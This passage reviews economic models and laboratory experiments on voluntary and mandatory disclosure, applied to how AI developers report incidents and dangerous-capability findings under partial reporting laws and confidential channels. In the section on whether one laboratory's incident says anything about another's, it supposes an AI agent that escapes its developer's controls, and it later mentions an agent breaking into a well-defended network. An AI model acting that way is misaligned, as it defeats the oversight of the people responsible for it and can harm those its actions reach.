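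### Losing the excuse for silence

The argument for crowding in starts from cases where one firm disclosed bad news and others in its industry followed. After Citibank revealed how many of its Third World loans were in default, other banks made similar announcements. After Chambers Development took a write-off for its waste disposal arrangements, other waste companies did too. Dye and Sridharan (1995) proposed a theory of such sequences in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*.

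In the Dye model, a silent firm may have nothing to report. In the 1995 version, a hidden event affects whether firms across the industry receive information. When some firms disclose, investors infer that the event has probably happened and that the silent firms have probably received information too.

For example, suppose there is a 5/9 chance of an event that makes firms look into a problem. If it happens, each firm has a 90 per cent chance of finding out its own quality. If it doesn't, no firm finds out anything. Before any firm discloses, the probability q that a firm has nothing to report is therefore 0.5. A single disclosure proves that the event happened, so q falls to 0.1 for every other firm.

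The quality cut-off below which informed firms stay silent, given by the Dye formula √q/(1 + √q), falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A firm that knows its quality is 0.3 would have stayed silent before, because customers valued a silent firm at 0.41. Customers now value a silent firm at 0.24, so the firm publishes. The share of informed firms willing to disclose rises from 59 to 76 per cent.

The other firms lose their excuse whether the first firm disclosed an excellent result or a dreadful one. *Multi-firm voluntary disclosures for correlated operations* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2014) points out that the hidden event in this model contains no information about the firms' business.

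A legal duty on Alder strengthens this effect in both directions, making Dogwood's silence look more suspicious when Alder reports and less suspicious when Alder is silent. If Alder must disclose whatever it knows and always obeys, its silence shows that it knows nothing. In the same example, the chance that the event happened then falls from 5/9 to 1/9, q for Dogwood rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and Dogwood's cut-off rises to 0.49.

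### The condition that separates the two

Customers may learn from a rival's report how good Dogwood's product is, in which case the report replaces part of what Dogwood's own report would have told them. Or they may learn that Dogwood must have something to report, which makes its silence harder to explain.

Both effects fit into one calculation if disclosure has a cost, c. Let customers think that a firm's quality lies anywhere in a range of width w, with every value equally likely, and write k for c/w, the cost relative to the customers' uncertainty. The share s of informed firms that stay silent then solves

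(1 − q)s² + 2[q − (1 − q)k]s − q(1 + 2k) = 0.

If disclosure is free, this gives the Dye cut-off. If every firm is informed, it gives s = 2k, the result for costly disclosure. A rival's report can lower q, which makes more firms disclose. It can also narrow the range w, which raises k and makes fewer firms disclose, because each gains less from doing so.

The table gives the share of informed firms that stay silent when disclosure costs 0.1 and the range is at first 1 wide.

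| | Rivals' reports leave the range unchanged | Rivals' reports halve the range |
|---|---|---|
| Customers still think the firm may well know nothing (q = 0.5) | 52% | 63% |
| Customers now think the firm almost certainly knows (q = 0.1) | 35% | 49% |

When both happen at once, their effects nearly cancel, and silence falls from 52 to 49 per cent. If the range shrank to a quarter of its original width instead, 82 per cent would stay silent, even with q at 0.1. The unbound firm discloses more if its rivals' reports mainly remove its excuse for silence, and less if they mainly supply the information its own report would give.

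In a more elaborate model by Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, firms share the same business conditions but observe them with different amounts of error. The presence of other firms raises each firm's cut-off, because good news from one suggests good conditions for all. But firms with less precise information than average also have a reason to lower their cut-offs, since investors give more weight to their rivals' more precise reports. As a result, some firms disclose less than they would alone and others more.

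The outside information can also come from sources other than rivals, such as financial analysts. In *The Effect of Exogenous Information on Voluntary Disclosure and Market Quality* (2020), wider analyst coverage increases a firm's voluntary disclosure if the analysts mostly discover things that its manager doesn't know. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021) found in *Disclosing to informed traders* that a firm's own mandatory disclosure can also increase its manager's incentive to volunteer more when investors have private information.

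### Why bad news comes in clusters

Public news can also prompt a silent firm to disclose by changing what customers assume about its quality. Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer modelled this in 2011 to explain why companies in the same industry often announce bad news together, but not good news.

In the Dye model with a quarter of firms uninformed, customers value a silent firm at 1/3, so a firm that knows its quality is 0.3 stays silent. If bad public news then convinces everybody that no firm is better than 0.6, the value of a silent firm falls to 0.2, and the firm at 0.3 can gain by disclosing. Other informed firms between 0.2 and 1/3 also disclose, so several poor results appear at once. Good public news raises the value of staying silent, so it gives these firms no reason to disclose.

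Firms that expect public news may also wait for it. A disclosure can't be taken back, and a firm that speaks early loses the chance that good news will raise its price further. Acharya, in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, describes a possible "information blackout" before the news, when firms volunteer nothing. If outsiders are due to publish something about the whole industry on a known date, firms could therefore delay disclosures before that date and, if the news is bad, several could disclose soon afterwards.

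In that model the public news comes from outside. In *The Asset Pricing Implications of Plausible Deniability* (Back, Carlin and Kazempour, 2021), it comes from a second firm, which also chooses when to disclose. A firm may now stay silent even when disclosure would immediately raise its price, because the other firm might announce good news that raises its price without it having to disclose. This reason to wait is strongest when the firms are moderately correlated, because an unrelated firm's news doesn't affect the price, and an identical firm can't announce anything better than what the first already knows about itself. As in the earlier model, the second disclosure tends to follow sooner when the first is bad news.

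This suggests that under a partial reporting law, a bound firm's bad news could prompt more disclosure by unbound firms than its good news would. But the effect depends on timing, because an unbound firm that expects its rival to report good news next month has a reason to say nothing this month.

### Stronger enforcement can make silence look better

In the models discussed so far, firms with a duty to disclose obey the law. Franke and Simons allow these firms to break it, and find that stricter enforcement changes disclosure by firms that have no duty.

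In the model, the law requires a firm to disclose if its quality v is below a threshold A. An inspector catches a hidden violation with probability e(A − v)/A, where e is the intensity of enforcement. A firm that is caught must reveal its quality and pay a fine of ρ times what it gained by hiding.

Hiding stops paying when the inspector's probability reaches 1/(1 + ρ), which gives the compliance cut-off:

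v = A[1 − 1/((1 + ρ)e)].

Informed firms below a cutoff that is lower than A comply with the duty to report, and those between that cutoff and A illegally stay silent. Above A, where silence is legal, firms worth less than the price silent firms receive stay silent, and the best firms disclose voluntarily. Firms with nothing to report are also silent.

Here is one case, in which A = 0.2, the fine equals the gain, and one firm in ten is uninformed. Silent firms are counted before the inspector acts.

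| Out of 1,000 firms | Weaker enforcement (e = 0.6) | Stronger enforcement (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose because they must | 30 | 90 |
| Illegally silent | 150 | 90 |
| Legally silent, with a known result | 74 | 108 |
| Nothing to report | 100 | 100 |
| Disclose voluntarily | 646 | 612 |
| Compliance cut-off | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Price of silence | 0.283 | 0.320 |
| Average mispricing | 0.050 | 0.046 |

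Stronger enforcement makes 60 more of the worst firms comply. The remaining silent firms are better on average, so the price a silent firm gets rises from 0.283 to 0.320. A firm with a quality of 0.3 used to disclose to avoid being confused with the worst firms, but it can now get more by staying silent. In all, 34 firms that used to disclose voluntarily stop doing so.

Average mispricing, the gap between a firm's price and its true quality, still falls. The disclosures the law adds correct larger pricing errors than the lost ones did. Under weak enforcement, a firm worth 0.05 could hide and sell for 0.283. The firms that stop disclosing are worth almost exactly what customers pay for a silent firm, so their silence misleads customers very little.

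Franke and Simons also conclude that stronger enforcement makes fewer firms' qualities public overall. However, their formula for the silent group appears to count the width of the illegally silent band twice. If it is counted once, stronger enforcement reduces the number of firms still silent after the inspector has acted, from 287 to 276 per 1,000 in this example, because the extra compliance outweighs the fall in voluntary disclosure.

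In this model, better detection increases compliance more than larger fines do, because it makes both exposure and payment more likely. Starting from e = 0.6, a 50 per cent increase in detection raises the compliance cut-off from 0.033 to 0.089, while a 50 per cent increase in the fine raises it only to 0.067.

Firms just above the threshold also have a reason to support the law, because they don't have to disclose anything and they gain when it removes worse firms from the silent group. Firms that are hiding illegally want the threshold lowered. If firms voted on small changes to the threshold, no majority would move it from about 0.15 under the weaker enforcement or from 0.22 under the stronger. An AI developer's support for a reporting law therefore doesn't prove that it expects to report much itself.

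### A duty on a class of firms

In this model, any firm has the duty to disclose if its quality is low enough. Under American AI laws, the duty depends first on the developer's computing power and then on how bad the incident was. The model therefore fits the coverage gap between events better than the gap between firms.

Alder, considered alone, must report a severe accident but need not report a near miss. If customers could see the reports but enforcement were weak, they might suspect that Alder was hiding a severe accident when it reported nothing. Alder could then gain by revealing that it had only had a near miss. If enforcement were strong, customers could already infer from the lack of a report that Alder had probably not had a severe accident, so Alder would have much less reason to mention the near miss.

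For Dogwood, the result depends on whether customers know that it is unbound. Suppose a quarter of firms have nothing to report and disclosure is free, so that a third of the firms with something to report hide it. A law then requires half the firms to disclose everything they know, and they all obey. A bound firm is now silent only when it has nothing to report. If customers can't tell which firms are bound, they think better of every silent firm, and the share of unbound firms with something to report that hide it rises from 33 to 39 per cent. If customers can tell, the share stays at 33 per cent.

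In this example, partial coverage crowds out voluntary disclosure only because customers treat all silent firms alike. Customers of AI developers might well do the same, because whether American state law binds a developer depends on how much computing its training took, which many customers won't know. A public list of bound developers would let customers tell which silent developers are bound, without requiring any unbound developer to disclose more.

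### Does one laboratory's incident say anything about another's?

All these effects assume that the audience can learn something about one firm from another's disclosure. For AI incidents, that depends on the cause. If Alder's agent escaped its controls because of a training method that most developers use, Dogwood's agents may well do the same. If both companies rented the same faulty test environment, Dogwood can learn from Alder's report where to look, and everybody else knows that Dogwood has this information. If an Alder employee left a password in a public file, the audience learns very little about Dogwood.

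The second case is close to the premise of Dye and Sridharan. Before Alder's report, Dogwood could plausibly say it hadn't noticed anything. A month later, customers would expect it to have searched its logs. A report should therefore prompt more disclosure by other developers if it describes the cause of an accident in enough detail for them to check their own systems than if it merely announces the accident.

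When developers can no longer plead ignorance, one with no accidents has nothing new to publish, but one with a mild accident may disclose it. Suppose a mild accident costs a developer $20 million in business once customers learn of it, and a severe one costs $100 million. If customers at first think a silent developer has a 10 per cent chance of having had each kind, silence costs it an expected $12 million. A developer with a mild accident therefore keeps quiet, because disclosure would cost it $20 million.

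Now Alder reports a flaw that its rivals probably share, and customers raise both probabilities to 30 per cent. Silence then costs $36 million, so a developer with a mild accident does better by admitting it. Once all such developers have spoken, the silent ones are either clean or concealing something severe, and the cost of silence rises to $43 million. The clean developers lose the most, because they have done nothing wrong but can't show it. The most severe accidents stay hidden throughout. The run of similar disclosures by AI companies in the summer of 2026 looks like such a cluster, but companies that share a problem may also find it independently at the same time.

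The free-riding that Admati and Pfleiderer describe is less likely with incident reports. In their model, a firm decides how informative its report will be before it knows whether the news is good, whereas a developer deciding whether to report an accident already knows. The hospital also can't learn from a report of Alder's accident whether Dogwood has had one. Their model fits capability reports better. If Alder publishes a thorough study of how models of a certain size behave in cyberattacks, customers may think they know roughly what Dogwood's model can do, and Dogwood can save the cost of a similar study. A partial law could therefore lead the developers it doesn't cover to publish fewer capability reports but admit more mild accidents.

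Developers with no duty to report may also respond to the threat of one. Suijs et al. (2019) model firms that disclose more to prevent a threatened rule. Each firm would rather leave this to the others, so the amount each discloses may vary widely. California's proposals to widen its definition of an incident create this pressure, though a developer that thinks the change is inevitable gains nothing by disclosing more to prevent it.

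American states keep incident reports confidential, so only officials can currently draw these inferences from them. If Alder's report describes a flaw that other developers probably share, officials can ask Dogwood whether it has checked for the same flaw, and Dogwood can no longer expect them to assume it is silent out of ignorance.

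## Theory: safety warnings that rivals also read

When a developer warns in a safety report that its model can do something dangerous, competitors who read the report learn that the developer has built a model with that capability, and they may speed up their own research in response. A developer that expects this has a reason to keep quiet about the danger.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, was a warning of this kind. It announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix their software, and it withheld details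 of unpatched flaws. But it also published benchmark results, including the highest scores so far on several coding tasks.

A week later, OpenAI offered vetted security professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. In a blog post, Willison (2026) interpreted this as a response to Mythos. The timing is weak evidence for that, because OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes an extension of a programme that began in February, in preparation for more capable OpenAI models.

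Ding introduces a model of such warnings with the example of Mythos, but cautions that public records don't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. If OpenAI did react, it may have reacted to the benchmark scores rather than the warning. Giving defenders more access is also different from rushing a more powerful model. Mathematics offers a clearer case of a laboratory responding to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

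### The laboratory and its rival

Ding models what a rival can infer from a warning alone, without benchmark scores. A laboratory evaluates its AI and privately learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, or *hazard*, and whether its research has reached a milestone that puts it ahead, making it *advanced*. Any laboratory can find hazards, but advanced ones find them more often.

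A laboratory with evidence of a hazard can publish a warning or stay silent. If it warns, defenders take precautions, such as patching vulnerable software. Its rival sees whether there was a warning and either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, for example by starting a training run early.

Let b be the laboratory's benefit from reporting, k its reporting cost, x the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning, and K the laboratory's loss if that happens. Compared with staying silent, a warning is worth

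b − k − Kx.

The loss K is larger for an advanced laboratory (K_H) than for other laboratories (K_L), because an advanced laboratory has a lead to lose. The reporting cost k is spread evenly across laboratories from 0 to C.

After a warning, the rival's expected gain from accelerating is

m·v_H + (1 − m)·v_L − c − h,

where m is its belief that the laboratory is advanced, v_H and v_L are the commercial values of moving early when the laboratory is or isn't advanced, c is the ordinary cost of accelerating, and h is the extra risk of rushing once somebody has confirmed a hazard. The confirmed hazard makes the rival more cautious. The suggestion that it is falling behind makes it less so, because v_H is larger than v_L: the market is still open, and a rival that moves quickly can take part of it.

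Suppose moving early is worth 10 to the rival if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't, with c = 3 and h = 2. The rival then accelerates if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced exceeds u = 5/10 = 1/2. Without a warning, the rival keeps to its schedule because most laboratories aren't advanced.

### Why advanced laboratories warn less often

Let q be the share of advanced laboratories among those with a hazard finding. (In the Dye model, q was the share of firms with nothing to report.) Take q = 0.6, K_L = 1, K_H = 2, C = 5 and b = 2.

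If the rival never accelerated, any laboratory with a reporting cost below 2 would warn, which is 40 per cent of each kind. Six out of ten warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would want to accelerate. But if it always accelerated, no advanced laboratory would warn, and the rival would be chasing laboratories that had no lead. In equilibrium it therefore accelerates after some warnings and not others, which it will do only if exactly half of them come from advanced laboratories:

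0.6(b − 2x)/5 = 0.4(b − x)/5, which gives x = b/4.

With b = 2, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories report (2 − 1)/5 = 20 per cent of their hazards, and others report (2 − 0.5)/5 = 30 per cent. If an advanced laboratory and one without a lead had identical evidence and the same reporting cost of 1.25, the advanced one would stay silent and the other would warn the public.

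If b rises to 2.5, perhaps because a government pays for reports, advanced laboratories report 25 per cent of hazards and others 37.5 per cent, but the rival accelerates after 62.5 per cent of warnings. The rival still sees a 50 per cent chance that a laboratory that warns is advanced. If its behaviour didn't change, the higher reward would increase the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories, and the rival accelerates just often enough to prevent that increase.

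The reward would increase the number of warnings by a quarter and acceleration by 56 per cent. An official who judged the reward by reading the warnings would think it was working, because there would be more of them, all true, and the same share would come from advanced laboratories. Rivals' belief that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory stays exactly constant only because the model has a single threshold at which rivals accelerate. If rivals face different costs, Ding finds that this belief rises a little with the reward, but reporting and acceleration still rise together.

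If b is no larger than K_L, there can also be an equilibrium in which no laboratory warns because each expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of a lead. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile because the laboratories with the most to gain from warning are those without a lead, and a rival that understood this wouldn't accelerate after a warning.

### When warnings reduce accidents

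A warning lowers the risk of an accident through patching and raises it through acceleration. Ding assumes that an accident would harm both laboratories, and shows that voluntary warnings make accidents less likely on balance when a laboratory's only reward for warning is the lower risk. The laboratory has to pay to report and may lose part of its lead, so it wouldn't warn unless patching reduced its own risk by more than the expected acceleration increased it. The rival faces the same accident, so its risk falls too.

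Suppose patching lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, acceleration raises it by 4, and the laboratory would lose 25 in an accident. Patching is then worth 0.5 to the laboratory, so b is 0.5 without a subsidy. The table uses the same values of K, q, u and C as before and shows what happens to 10,000 hazard findings, 6,000 of which belong to advanced laboratories.

| | No subsidy (b = 0.5) | Subsidy of 0.5 (b = 1) | Subsidy of 1.5 (b = 2) | Subsidy of 2 (b = 2.5) |
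|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Times the rival accelerates | 75 | 300 | 1,200 | 1,875 |
| Accidents prevented by patching | 12 | 24 | 48 | 60 |
| Accidents caused by acceleration | 3 | 12 | 48 | 75 |
| Net change in accidents | −9 | −12 | 0 | +15 |

A small subsidy helps because the laboratory ignores the losses an accident would cause other people and so warns too rarely. Above 0.5, each increase in the subsidy does more harm through acceleration than good through patching. At 1.5 the warnings have no net effect on accidents, and at 2 they make accidents more likely. If the laboratory already had enough at stake in an accident, the best subsidy would be zero. These results cover only accidents and leave out the value of faster innovation and the cost of the subsidy.

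Legal protection for laboratories that report, or good publicity, would have the same effect as a government subsidy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic on a podcast of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. If a warning impresses customers or investors, the laboratory's decision to issue it no longer shows that the warning reduces risk. The same is true if patching mainly protects the laboratory's own users while acceleration endangers everyone else. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic gained commercially from the Mythos announcement, so the model can't show whether that warning made the world safer.

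### Adding a confidential channel

A laboratory could warn defenders confidentially to avoid informing its rival. Ding adds a confidential channel to the model, which reaches fewer defenders than a public warning does. An advanced laboratory then uses this channel, giving up some of the benefit of patching to keep its lead hidden.

Suppose a confidential report reaches enough defenders to lower the accident risk by 1 percentage point instead of 2, and both channels earn the subsidy of 1.5. A public warning is still worth 2 to the laboratory before costs, and a confidential report is worth 1.75. In the equilibrium where some laboratories still warn publicly, the rival accelerates after only one public warning in eight. An advanced laboratory is then indifferent between the channels, because the extra 0.25 from going public equals the expected loss of 2 × 1/8 = 0.25 if it does. Laboratories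 without a lead all choose the public channel.

| Out of 10,000 hazard findings | Public only | Both channels | Confidential only, half the effect | Confidential only, full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings | 2,400 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidential reports | 0 | 600 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| Times the rival accelerates | 1,200 | 375 | 0 | 0 |
| Net change in accidents | 0 | −51 | −35 | −80 |

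Public warnings increase when the confidential channel opens, even though some advanced laboratories move to it. The rival still thinks that half of the laboratories that warn publicly are advanced. If it thought fewer were, it would stop accelerating, and advanced laboratories would have no reason to use the confidential channel, which is weaker. In Ding's own example, which uses different numbers, the rival accelerates after 61 per cent of public warnings without the confidential channel and 8 per cent with it, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much with the channel.

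The confidential channel also makes subsidies safer. If both kinds of report earn the same subsidy, raising it doesn't change the difference in value between them, so the rival still accelerates after one public warning in eight. But if a confidential report were worth less than 1 in this example, no laboratory would use the channel, and the result would be the same as with public warnings alone.

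O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) had already proposed such a channel for the United States in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Developers, outside evaluators and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinating office, ideally inside the government. The office would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", giving them as much time as possible before the public found out. Reporting would preferably be compulsory for developers of the most advanced models.

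One of the proposal's scenarios looks a lot like Mythos. Partway through a training run, a company discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the government, and federal agencies work with the company to find and patch the flaws. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. Anthropic also discussed Mythos with American officials, but it announced the model publicly.

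O'Brien and colleagues thought companies would hesitate to report because they feared leaked trade secrets, damaged reputations and legal trouble. They therefore proposed exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and leaving model architecture, training data and training methods out of the reports. These precautions would stop a rival from copying the AI model, but not from accelerating as it does in Ding's model, where the warning contains no technical details and the rival reacts to the warning being issued at all. To prevent that, a confidential channel has to hide that a report exists, or at least who sent it, which is difficult if, as O'Brien and colleagues expected, most reports come from five to ten companies.

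Some of the best defenders are also rivals of the developer issuing the warning. The proposal lists advanced AI companies among its defenders, partly so that they can check their own models for the same danger. Google, which develops competing models, was one of Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos. A coordinator could tell other AI companies what to test for without naming the source, but a company that knew the industry well might guess who it was.

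Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, give another reason to reach defenders first. An attacker needs only a working exploit, but a defender has to build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. In their model, giving both sides the same AI at once doesn't help the defender, but giving it to the defender first does. The model has no rival laboratory, so its argument for early access doesn't depend on rivals accelerating.

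### If the law requires the warning

Ding uses compulsory publication as a benchmark. In the example above, if an authority published hazard findings chosen at random, 60 per cent of them would come from advanced laboratories. The rival would accelerate every time, compared with half the time after a voluntary warning. A voluntary warning signals less progress because advanced laboratories are more likely to keep quiet.

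Ding doesn't model a duty that binds only some laboratories, but we can infer from the benchmark how one might work. Suppose Alder must publish all its hazard findings and Dogwood may choose which to publish. Because Alder can't select what it reports, a rival learns more about Alder's progress from its report than it would about Dogwood's from a voluntary warning. The duty therefore puts Alder's lead at greater risk, in addition to any business it loses because of the bad news.

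Dogwood could also suffer if the rival doesn't know which laboratories are bound. If half of them are bound and b is 2, so many warnings come from bound advanced laboratories that the rival accelerates after every warning. Advanced unbound laboratories then stop warning, and other unbound laboratories report 20 per cent of their hazards instead of 30. Out of every 100 hazards that unbound laboratories find, the public hears about eight instead of 24. The duty wouldn't affect voluntary warnings if the rival could tell who is bound, so a public list of bound developers would help here too.

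For every 10,000 hazard findings in this example, a universal duty to publish would prevent 200 accidents and cause 400. It would cause more than it prevents only because the example assumes that acceleration raises the risk twice as much as patching lowers it. If patching lowered the risk by 5 percentage points, publication would prevent 100 more accidents than it caused. A duty to report in confidence would cause no accidents, provided that nothing leaked.

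American state laws mostly avoid this problem because incident reports stay confidential and developers publish risk assessments only when they deploy a model. By then, rivals can usually test the model themselves. The problem would be worse if a state made developers publish dangerous findings about unreleased models. Among accidents, it would apply mainly to those that reveal a model's skill, such as an agent breaking into a well-defended network.

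Confidential records could also show whether advanced laboratories do withhold more. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator keep a log of all evaluations, including those that produced no public warning, so that researchers can compare the log with the public warnings. To find out whether a warning made a rival accelerate, researchers would also need to know what the rival had planned beforehand.

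### When news of progress discourages a rival

In other models, a firm reveals its progress to make its rival give up. Ding cites two from 2026. Pavel Kocourek and Eugen Kováč study when news of a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing. In the model by Shao, Wu and Zhang, a milestone shows both that a project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead, and firms disclose it when the discouraging effect is stronger.

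*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek 2021), which contains an earlier version of the first model, shows how both reactions can occur. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each chooses how much effort to make, and can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing its technology. If progress is public and the firms don't discount the future, Kocourek's equations imply that a firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by about 30 per cent when its rival makes one. A firm that already has a breakthrough raises its effort by about 76 per cent when its rival catches up.

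A firm that reveals a breakthrough therefore gains if its rival is still behind and loses if the two are level. It doesn't know which is the case, so its choice depends on how hard the research is. When breakthroughs take a long time, the rival is probably still behind, and firms reveal theirs at once. When they come quickly, firms never reveal them. When the pace is in between, each firm would like the other to reveal first. Firms always do better when disclosure is voluntary, which gives them a commercial reason to oppose making it compulsory, though the differences in Kocourek's calculations are small.

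The choice between these models and Ding's depends mainly on whether the rival thinks it can still catch up. Ding notes that if the lead were too large to close, v_H would be smaller than v_L, and evidence of progress would discourage the rival. Advanced laboratories would then have more reason to warn than less advanced ones. The inference about partial duties would also reverse, because voluntary warnings would come disproportionately from advanced laboratories, and a bound laboratory's report would signal less progress than a voluntary one.

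*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) uses data on individual clinical trials and finds that news of a strong competitor's interim success deters drug companies from investing in the same therapeutic area, while news of a weak competitor's success encourages them to invest. In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004), the leader's disclosure helps its rival technically, but the leader sometimes discloses anyway because doing so shows commitment and may persuade the rival to quit.

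*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that very large rewards for winning discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (2025) finds that policies promoting disclosure by every firm may backfire, especially when competition is severe. It favours a moderate subsidy, as Ding does, but for a different reason, which is that such a subsidy leads firms to adopt disclosure policies that differ from one another.

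Ding assumes that rivals can still close the lead, which looks closer to the position of the largest AI developers in April 2026. OpenAI had already rated one of its released models as highly capable in cybersecurity and expected more powerful ones within months, so it had little reason to think Mythos had put the market out of reach. A small developer several years behind might have concluded from the same announcement that it could not catch up.

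## Laboratory experiments on disclosure and silence

Unravelling depends on customers assuming the worst about a firm that says nothing. It is hard to check whether real customers do this, because outsiders rarely learn what a silent firm was hiding. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what was withheld and can compare it with what participants guess.

### Guessing a hidden number

The standard design comes from Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it to a receiver or sends a blank message. Lying is impossible. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the truth, and the sender earns more the higher the guess:

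sender's points = 110 − 20 × (5 − guess)^1.4

receiver's points = 110 − 20 × |number − guess|^1.4

The sender earns 110 points if the receiver guesses 5, 57 if the guess is 3, and 17 if it is 2, but loses 29 if it is 1. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher reveals it, and receivers guess 1 when the sender reveals nothing.

Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about blank messages. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs.

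In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) repeated the game at the University of Nottingham with the same payoff formulas and no feedback. Of the 173 participants, mostly undergraduates, 68 played the version with one sender and one receiver. The rest played in groups of three, with two senders competing for one receiver. Everybody played 30 rounds and earned about £12.

| | One sender | Two competing senders |
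|---|---|---|
| Senders who revealed a 1 | 7% | 9% |
| Senders who revealed a 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Senders who revealed a 3 | 71% | 85% |
| Senders who revealed a 4 | 91% | 98% |
| Senders who revealed a 5 | 97% | 98% |
| Average number behind a blank message | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Receivers' average guess about a blank | 2.29 | 2.23 |

With one sender, receivers overestimated silent senders by 0.44, which was enough to change the best choice for a sender with a 2. Revealing the 2 earned 17 points. Silence would have earned about 10 if receivers had guessed the correct average of 1.85, but it earned about 29 at their actual average guess of 2.29. Three-quarters of the senders with a 2 made the better choice and stayed silent.

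Trusting receivers don't explain all the silence, though. Senders with a 3 got 57 points if they revealed it, about twice what they got by staying silent, but 29 per cent of them hid it.

The average guess is what we would see if 38 per cent of receivers treated a silent sender as average, guessing 3, and the others guessed correctly. That gives a rough laboratory value for the share of naive customers in the theoretical models, though the real receivers were probably less neatly divided. Sheth also asked receivers how often they thought senders revealed each number. Their answers implied that the numbers withheld by silent senders averaged 1.99, which was close to the truth, but their guesses averaged 2.29. So about two-thirds of the error came from failing to act on their own beliefs.

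### Does experience make people more sceptical?

The results of an older experiment were much closer to the theory. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, set up markets in which sellers knew more than buyers about the quality of an item. A seller could reveal the quality or make buyers bid blind. The assumption that buyers "assume the worst" predicted behaviour well, but only as the market unravelled over the course of the experiment.

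Even Sheth's receivers, who never learned how they had done, lowered their guesses about blank messages by roughly half a point over the 30 rounds. People can evidently become more sceptical with practice. Jin and colleagues' finding applies specifically to people who don't get repeated feedback.

The version without feedback seems to fit AI incidents better. A hospital that trusts Dogwood's silence may never find out whether Dogwood had an accident, so it may never learn that its trust was misplaced. It has a better chance of learning this with capability reports, because it can try the model itself.

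### When the sender may know nothing

In the guessing game, the receiver knows that the sender has a number. King and Wallin (1991), in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*, tested the situation in the Dye model, where a silent firm may have nothing to report. In their experiments, a manager owned an asset and sometimes received private information about its value, and investors bid for it. The results, as summarised by Ackert, Church and Sankar (1998) in *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition*, match the theory's predictions. Managers disclosed fully when investors knew the managers were informed and rules prevented fraud, and only partially when investors didn't know whether the managers were informed.

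Ackert and colleagues' own experiments gave the theory less support. They paired 96 students as managers and competitors, who each chose how much to produce. The manager had a 100, 90 or 70 per cent chance of learning the cost of production, and could tell the competitor or say nothing. When both firms had the same costs, managers disclosed high costs, which discourage a competitor from producing, more often than low ones. Competitors reacted as expected, cutting production when told of the highest cost and raising it when told of the lowest.

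When competitors knew for certain that the manager was informed, managers should have disclosed everything, but they stayed silent more than half the time and disclosed less often than when there was some doubt. In a second experiment, where the information concerned only the manager's own costs, neither the news nor the probability that the manager was informed significantly affected disclosure.

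King and Wallin's results support the argument that one firm's report pushes others to disclose by removing their excuse for silence, but those of Ackert and colleagues don't. King and Wallin's managers faced investors bidding for an asset, while Ackert and colleagues' managers faced a competitor deciding how much to produce. The excuse may matter more with customers and investors than with rivals, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to settle that.

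### A silent sender beside one who discloses

Of these experiments, Sheth's three-person version is the closest to a hospital comparing Alder with Dogwood. The receiver saw both senders' messages side by side, guessed both numbers and named a preferred sender. The computer then chose one sender to be paid, with a 75 per cent chance of picking the preferred one, and the other earned nothing.

Competition made senders reveal their numbers more often, by 7 to 8 percentage points overall, with most of the increase among those with a 2 or a 3. Revealing was to their advantage, since receivers preferred the sender who revealed in 482 of the 495 cases where only one did.

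Silent senders lost business, but receivers' opinion of them hardly changed. Receivers guessed about the same number for a silent sender whether or not the other sender had disclosed. Because more senders with middling numbers now disclosed, the average undisclosed number fell to 1.62. The average guess stayed about the same, so the overestimate grew from 0.44 to 0.62. Receivers still earned more than in the one-sender game because they saw more of the numbers.

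There are two problems with applying this to AI developers. The first is that receivers earned points for accuracy, so a revealed number was useful to them even if it was bad. In 80 of 85 cases, they preferred a sender who had revealed a 1 or a 2 to one who had stayed silent. A hospital wouldn't see Alder's admission of three accidents as a reason to choose it.

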